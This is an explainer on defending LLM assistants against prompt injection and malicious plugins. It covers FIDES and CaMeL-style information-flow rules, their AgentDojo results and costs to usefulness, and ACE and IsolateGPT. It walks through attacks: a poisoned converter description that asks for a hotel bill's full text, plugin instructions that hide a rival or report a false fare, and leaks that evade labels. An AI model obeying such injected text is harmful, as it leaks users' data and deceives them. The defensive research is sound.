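Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for blocking tool calls. The first allows a call with important consequences only if the decision to make it and its arguments depend on trusted data alone. The second allows a call that sends data out of the assistant only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

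### One rule applied to the hotel bill

Suppose the client enforces the second rule for the user with four plugins. The permitted readers of an email are its sender and its recipients, as in FIDES. The converter's description contains a request for the full text of any bill "for context".

1. The user asks for the total of the hotel bill in yen.
2. The email connector returns the bill. The client labels it as untrusted, with the hotel and the user as its permitted readers.
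3. The model follows the converter's description and writes a call containing the amount, the two currency codes and the text of the bill.
4. The client checks the call before sending it. The converter runs on its author's server, so the author would receive the bill, but the author is not one of its permitted readers.
5. The client refuses the call. The text of the bill never reaches the converter.

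The client didn't have to recognize the description as malicious, and the theft failed even though the model was deceived.

Suppose instead that the converter is legitimate and requires only an amount and two currency codes. When the user makes the same request, the client blocks this call too, because the amount came from the email and so has the same permitted readers. The rule would also stop the assistant from emailing the total to a colleague who did not receive the hotel's message.

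The user could approve each exception, but that would bring back approval fatigue. Another option is to drop the second rule when the decision to send the data is based only on trusted information. Costa and colleagues reason that such a transfer can be assumed intentional. The email to the colleague could then go ahead, because the user asked for it. However, FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a call prompted by the malicious converter's description would also qualify, and the converter's author would receive the whole bill.

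A narrower exception would let the converter receive one short number and two currency codes taken from an email, but no other text. FIDES can include a value's type in its label, so a policy could make this distinction. The converter's author would still learn the amount, which the conversion requires. But someone has to write the exception, and Qu and colleagues warn that writing policies for each tool becomes impractical with many third-party plugins.

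FIDES normally labels a user's own messages as public, so the user could type in the amount and have it converted. But the tools in ContextLeak, which collected what users had typed, could receive those messages too unless the developer chose a stricter label.

### The loss in usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o, 152 attack attempts succeeded without protection, and none succeeded with FIDES and its policies. When they turned the policies off but kept the variables that hide untrusted text from the model, 21 attempts succeeded, so hiding the text was not enough by itself.

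These counts leave out cases where the researchers judged AgentDojo's scoring to be wrong. Under the benchmark's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against the full system. The researchers also used the benchmark to choose the labels, marking a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks appeared in it. A real client would have to label data without knowing where attacks will come from.

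The table shows how many tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The "simple labels" version applies the policies without hiding anything in variables, so one untrusted result affects everything the model does afterwards. The last column covers tasks in which the right next step depends on the content of the data.

| Setting | No protection | Simple labels | FIDES | Next step depends on data |
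|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Part of this large drop reflects the model's difficulty with variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and today's models would probably lose less.

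A better model can't remove the rest of the loss. Many of the banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to schedule a payment. The policies forbid this because an attacker could have written the file. A user who asks an assistant to "pay this bill" wants the bill to determine the amount and the recipient, and so does someone sending a fake bill.

CaMeL has a similar problem. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

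### Successors to CaMeL and FIDES

Garby and colleagues also found ways to leak data that CaMeL's labels miss. Suppose a program first records that a customer is rich, and changes this only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that makes the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the record as secret. A policy would then allow the program to send the record out, even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to influence the program, which CaMeL's design makes difficult.

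Their system tracks labels through a small programming language. They proved its security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Randori, an agent built on the system, completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, even though Randori's protections were always on. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The proof guarantees that labels follow the data, but a developer can still choose the wrong labels or allow a harmful exception.

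CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan runs. CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so a task can fail after the assistant has done part of the work. CaMeLoT maps every path the plan could take and checks each path against the rules. One rule forbids sending direct messages to untrusted recipients. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues simplify loops to keep the map finite, so the check can reject some safe plans.

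Researchers have also extended CaMeL to teams of agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey, describes multi-CaMeL, in which agents send one another trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another. The survey also covers work on how an agent can finish a task after a rule has blocked its first approach.

### Poisoned descriptions

A design that protects against hostile emails may still treat a hostile plugin's description as trustworthy. The table compares the designs on this point and on whether they can control what a plugin does with data it was supposed to receive.

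| Design | Effect of a poisoned description | Control over data the plugin rightly received |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Limited to the tools and data in that session | None |
| Sandbox | Can't loosen the sandbox's limits | Blocks destinations that are not approved |
| IsolateGPT | Can influence the choice of plugins | Plugin can contact only its own domain |
| ACE | Can't change the plan, but can affect which plugin carries it out | Plugin has limited access to the machine and other plugins |
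| CaMeL | May influence the plan | None after the call |
| FIDES | Counts as trusted | None after the call |

IsolateGPT's weakness is in the hub, where the planning model has to read the plugins' descriptions to choose between them. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) gave IsolateGPT two plugins that estimate taxi fares, one of them malicious. The malicious plugin's description included an instruction to leave out the other plugin whenever the user asked about fares. The hub left it out, and the user saw only one price.

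They also attacked the hub through a plugin's output. The malicious plugin returned an instruction to report a higher fare for its competitor. The plugin's own model repeated this instruction to the hub, which gave the user the false price. Wu and colleagues had shown that IsolateGPT could stop one taxi plugin from raising another's fare, but in their test, the instruction was in the malicious plugin's description. Separating the plugins did not help when another model later read their results together.

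Li, Mallick and colleagues instead propose ACE, a system that plans without seeing the installed plugins. Its plans use imaginary tools, such as one that loads a document and one that summarizes text. ACE then compares each real plugin with each imaginary tool separately, so instructions in a plugin's description can't make it reject a competitor. It also checks where data would go before running the plan. In the researchers' tests, ACE stopped the attacks that had worked on IsolateGPT and every attack in the InjecAgent benchmark. However, an attacker can still write a description that closely matches an imaginary tool. Li, Cui and colleagues used this method in *Les Dissonances* to make ACE choose a rival fare tool.

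CaMeL may be exposed for a different reason. Its threat model treats the system prompt as trusted, and tool definitions normally go there. If a poisoned description caused the planning model to write the attacker's address into the plan, the policy might not flag it. CaMeLoT, for instance, labels any fixed text in the plan as trusted. A rule about who may read the data could still stop the call, as it did with the hotel bill, but a rule that only checked whether the recipient was trusted would not.

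### Tool integrity

All these designs are less effective against a plugin that receives the right data and then misuses it. Preventing this requires the plugin to do only what it declares, a property Qu and colleagues named "tool integrity" in May 2026.

Qu and colleagues give CaMeL full marks for keeping injected instructions out of the plan and for controlling the data in tool calls, but none for tool integrity. CaMeL's policy can confirm that an email is going to the colleague the user named, but it can't control what the mail plugin does after receiving the message. The postmark-mcp plugin added its hidden recipient at that stage, so the call itself would have been correct and the policy would have approved it.

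Sandboxes can limit what an assistant and its tools can access. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the personal assistant OpenClaw in a sandbox that restricts its access to files, the operating system and the network. IronClaw, another system for OpenClaw, runs untrusted tools in separate containers, limits the addresses they can contact and protects the user's credentials. Qu and colleagues rate both as providing partial tool integrity, because a malicious plugin can still do harm with the permissions it has.

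Postmark-mcp, for example, needed only a mail plugin's normal permissions. Even if the plugin had never seen the user's password or token, the mail service would have accepted the extra recipient as part of an authorized request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions are authorized.

Qu and colleagues suggest running plugins in a monitored environment and comparing what they do with what they declare. A monitor that examined the messages reaching Postmark could have caught the extra recipient, but only if it tested a malicious version. A more careful attacker could also copy only messages that mention an invoice. To catch that, the monitor would have to keep checking real messages while the plugin was in use. If the plugin runs on its author's machine, the user can't monitor it at all.
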